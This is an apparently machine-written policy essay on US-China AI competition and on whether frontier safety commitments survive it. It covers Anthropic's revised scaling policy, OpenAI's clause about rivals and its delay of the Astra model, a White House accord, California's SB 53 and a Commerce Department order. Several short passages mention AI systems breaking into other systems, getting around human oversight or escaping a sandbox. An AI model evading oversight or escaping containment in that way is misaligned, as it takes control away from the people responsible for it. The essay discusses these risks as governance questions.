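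Beijing is hostile to American proposals but still takes the dangers of AI seriously, according to Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium. She argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Beijing is planning a good deal of regulation, including a comprehensive AI law.

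### Superintelligence or wide adoption

If the Chinese government isn't trying to build superintelligence, it would give up less by agreeing not to build it. Most of the evidence suggests it cares more about getting AI into factories, offices and public services. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a strategy in which Chinese companies publish the details of their models and sell access to them at a steep discount. This spreads Chinese AI quickly but brings in little money for training. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

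Beijing's chip policy is more revealing. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than China can make in quantity, and Beijing told its companies to hold off buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and wanted it first, would probably have bought every chip it could get.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. In written testimony to Congress, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, even though government policy favours AI adoption. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model by early 2027, the head of Z.ai replied that it wouldn't take that long. Epoch sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government is becoming more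 interested in AGI.

A country that mainly wants to adopt AI can still join the race without intending to. Each improvement that makes a model more useful to a factory may also make it better at AI research, and a company competing for customers has no reason to stop before its models reach that point. But such a country could accept a ban on full recursive self-improvement and still get almost everything it wants from AI, unlike a country whose goal is to be first.

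### What Trump and Xi agreed

AI was near the top of the agenda when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. He and Trump agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI and set up a way to notify each other of incidents. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on regulation.

The two governments have not yet defined an AI accident or decided which accidents they must report. They had planned to begin their dialogue in November, but Andrew Polk, who hosts the Trivium China Podcast, said soon after the summit that it was unclear exactly what it would mean. China may also not be open about a serious incident of its own. According to the podcast's summary, China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would close itself off.

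The agreement doesn't limit what either country builds. Its value will depend on whether the two governments report incidents that would otherwise stay secret, since each can already read about the public ones. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in publicly, so a report through the new channel would have added little. It would be far more useful to learn of a break-in by a Chinese military model, which China would be much less willing to report.

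### Can the United States restrict China and work with it?

IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, but also wants American and Chinese officials to draft guidelines together for rapid advances in AI. It argues that a longer lead would let American companies move compute from capabilities to safety and give American negotiators more leverage. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* likewise says that China is more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead.

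Chinese critics see the controls as a reason not to cooperate. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay from Fudan University, objects that American companies use distillation, a widely accepted technique, but call it theft when Chinese companies do. From Beijing's point of view, agreeing to slow down while the controls remain would make a disadvantage permanent. The controls also slow China without its consent, so it may wonder what it would get for agreeing to slow down further.

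On a visit to Washington, Qian met people who wanted the United States to have a bigger lead before slowing down. She asked how big the lead had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead feels too small, she argues, the United States will tighten its controls year after year and never reach the slowdown the controls were meant to allow.

Controls could still help a negotiation if the United States were willing to relax them in exchange for concessions. Rented compute would be a better thing to offer than exported chips, because the United States could cut off access if China broke its word, while chips can't be taken back. The Commerce Department already decides case by case who may supply rented compute under the November rule, so it could allow more in exchange for limits that inspectors can check. Both governments would dislike part of the deal, since Washington would be helping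 Chinese companies train models and Beijing would be depending on computers that Washington could switch off.

### What would show that China would reciprocate

IFP expects that by the end of 2026 a Chinese company will build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and Beijing's response may be an early test. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi will license such a model, lock it down or let the company release it freely. The commerce ministry has reportedly already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on their models, according to a July episode of the Trivium China Podcast. If Beijing kept a dangerous model from the public at some cost to its maker, that would show it can restrain its own companies, but not that it would stop them from training the next model.

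The planned AI law would be better evidence if it included Gao's limit on systems that can change their own goals and let a regulator enforce it. China could also provide better evidence by reporting an embarrassing incident that American intelligence hadn't already discovered, or by letting foreign inspectors into even one large data centre.

The United States could also slow down a little and watch what China does. On IFP's figures, it could give up half its research compute and still keep most of its lead. But the result would be easy to misread, because Chinese progress would probably slow anyway once there were fewer new American models to learn from. To show that it was holding back by choice, China would have to forgo a training run it already had the chips for and let someone verify that it had done so.

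## Do safety rules survive competition?

People who want to govern AI accept that competition makes a halt impossible but think safety rules can survive it. However, competition might also make any rule unworkable if it delays a developer as much as a pause would. Companies and governments have been writing safety rules for frontier AI since 2023 and have already weakened or dropped some of them.

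### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strictest promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

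Anthropic expected pressure from rivals. In a footnote, it explained that a model might need less protection if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were dangerous too. Only an extreme emergency could justify loosening the rules, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI.

Later versions treated rivals very differently.

| Version | If safeguards fall behind | If rivals are less careful |
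|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No excuse for Anthropic, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic restricts release and further training | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | Anthropic reports the risks and decides whether the benefits justify them | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |

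A footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge how much risk AI posed, including its own models, and urge the US government to regulate.

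Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

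Anthropic admits in the same document that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. In a post explaining it, Anthropic (2026) writes that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show the risk was low, but passing didn't prove the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models appear before such studies finish. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have had the same trouble measuring the danger, but it could have waited for the trial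 to finish.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that many people took the policy as a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The 2023 text supports the critic, because it allowed for revisions but rejected other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. In 2025, however, the policy's footnotes did give fair warning.

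Anthropic kept the parts of its safety policy that were not too burdensome, so it goes too far to call AI companies' safety commitments worthless, as some observers now do according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards that its policy required for models that might help someone make biological weapons, and it says the cost was reasonable. That month it also narrowed its security standard to exclude employees with privileged access who might try to steal a model.

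### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the two remaining promises to delay. Both concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that help double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

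Anthropic may be close to that threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, just short of a doubling, although METR may not have used the policy's baseline. But neither promise is likely to apply in a close race. With rivals only a few months behind, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was about to build a similar model. And a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

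Other parts of the policy have become stricter. Anthropic can still go ahead with a model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, but its board and the independent trust that helps govern the company must now both approve. Since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any risk report.

The company also says on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and it has since held back some training. It has therefore shown some restraint without the promise, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so.

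### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

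The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI would be comparing its model with a dangerous one already on the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company's model creates a 10% chance of disaster, and that each of four other companies would add two percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its two points small, but together they would nearly double the risk. Glover's bandits could have made the same excuse about a single bean. The requirement to stay more protective limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but the least careful developer sets that limit.

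OpenAI has also followed its framework when doing so slowed it down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" danger level, and during development too for models at the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI slowed the model's development, as the framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release two days later.

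The slowdown lasted about four weeks. OpenAI decided for itself how dangerous Astra was and when its safeguards were good enough. The company had also just learned of the Hugging Face break-in, so it might have been cautious that month even without any framework.

### How company rules spread

Anthropic counts the spread of such policies as a success. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its first, and that this is what it hoped a race to the top would achieve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives METR some of the credit for introducing the idea of responsible scaling policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also advised Anthropic on its 2023 policy, and several governments were working on their own proposals. So Anthropic probably helped the idea spread, but it wasn't the only influence.

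By May 2025, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI had also added exceptions to their policies that let them relax their own rules if a rival is careless. If companies watch one another closely enough to copy good rules, they can also copy loopholes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

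1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

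The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves room to turn these measures into law later. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD came to the meeting but didn't sign.

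Nobody can yet judge whether the companies will keep to the accord. But competition gives them little reason to break it, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all accepted the same controls on the same day, and none of the controls requires a company to stop training a dangerous model. Huang could therefore sign the accord while opposing a slower pace. It might still do some good if auditors find faults that a company would otherwise have missed, but a company could legally ignore any fault it found too slow or expensive to fix.

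### Laws that require disclosure

California has gone further with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company that breaks its own published plan faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that can raise $81 billion in a day.

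The law followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Companies have complied with SB 53 by writing new documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May 2026 to cover both SB 53 and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires. A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less in the document the law enforces. OpenAI's document covers models it has released, but covers internal models only where they might get around human oversight. That could include an agent that escapes from a sandbox, but probably not an employee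 who uses an unreleased model to plan an attack.

Rules like California's have spread. Anthropic points out that New York's RAISE Act and the European code also call for published plans to manage catastrophic risks. A company that has written one such plan can adapt it for another government, so each new law costs less to comply with than the one before.

### Delays in Europe and threats to state laws

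The European Union's AI Act has been harder to keep on schedule. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of these rules until as late as December 2027. It wanted to make European companies more competitive, but it also said the technical standards they needed in order to comply weren't ready.

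Both reasons were real, and the delay would have made some sense even without foreign competition. American lawmakers could face the same problem with standards. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a proposed federal framework relies on tests, measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors that don't exist yet and would take years to develop. A legislature that requires a test that doesn't exist yet will have to postpone the rule or accept a poor substitute.

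However, the Commission's proposal mostly concerned how people use AI, not the duties of frontier developers. Those duties cost large companies little, which may be partly why they have been easier to keep.

In the United States, competition with China has been a major argument for overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. His administration then released a framework asking Congress to override them without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the framework as a proposal in July 2026.

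A single federal law wouldn't necessarily weaken safety. It could bind every American developer equally, which no company policy can do, and Congress could make it stricter than California's. But a law that removed the states' rules without replacing them would leave developers bound by little more than their own promises.

### The order of 12 June

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a leading developer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said the letter ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

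The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, but other evidence supports Anthropic's account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and an American official confirmed that his department had sent it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department backed the demand with a threat of prosecution.

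Anthropic attributed the order to a vulnerability in its models. But Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reports that Lutnick cited the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models.

The order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department later let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners, and lifted the controls about three weeks after imposing them. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

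So competition didn't prevent the government from taking a leading company's best products off the market. But the order restricted who could use two finished models, and its reported terms didn't stop Anthropic from training a stronger one. It also gave other developers no published standard to meet. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) found that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation objected to the order.

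### A shorter review, in secret

Ten days before that letter, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. This was a notable change, since he had ended his predecessor's rules when he took office. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, calls the new approach more cautious and custodial.

Companies had already weakened the review. According to PPC Land (2026), an earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Trump delayed signing it after the industry and David Sacks objected, and the final order allows 30 days.

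The government then kept the details of the review private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia in August to clear up confusion about the rules, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. In September a coalition asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the review now works like a licensing system, in which the president, without clear authority from Congress, decides when companies may release their models.

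If that is right, the United States already has some of the power that supporters of pacing want, though it may not last. A company could challenge the review in court, and the next president could end it by signing an order.

### How much delay competition allows

The table compares the main American rules by how much they slow a developer down, whom they bind and who checks them.

| Rule | Delay | Whom it binds | Who checks | What happened |
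|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | No limit | Anthropic | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models | About four weeks for Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | Followed in August 2026 |
| White House accord | Little or none | Six companies, morally | Outside auditors and board committees | Too early to tell |
| SB 53 | Little or none | All large frontier developers | California | In force |
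| Federal review | Up to 30 days | Frontier developers, in theory by choice | Federal officials, in secret | Cut from 90 days before it began |
| Commerce Department's June order | About three weeks off the market | Anthropic | Commerce Department | Lifted |

Whether a safety rule survives competition seems to depend most on how much it burdens a company. Companies have accepted rules that require reports and audits, and OpenAI accepted a delay of about a month, but Anthropic dropped a promise that could have stopped it indefinitely while its rivals continued.

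A legal duty on every American developer should make a longer delay easier to bear, because no domestic rival could gain by ignoring it. This hasn't been properly tested, since no American law yet makes all frontier developers wait. But industry objections got the 90-day review of every American model cut to 30 days, which suggests that a common rule would still meet resistance. The longer review would not have put any American company at a disadvantage to another, but it would have postponed their sales and might have helped Chinese competitors.

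Outside checks may not stop a rule from weakening, but they help the public notice when it does. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes, so critics could see what the company had dropped. If officials relaxed the secret federal review, hardly anyone outside the government and the largest companies would know.

These cases make it hard to claim that competition allows rules but forbids slowing down. An agency that can hold a model for 30 days could hold it for 90 with the same staff and much the same powers, and a 90-day hold on every new model would amount to a slowdown. So people who support rules but call a slowdown impossible need to say how many days of delay competition allows. Judging by the rules companies have followed so far, the answer is about a month, but no government has yet tried to make them all wait longer.
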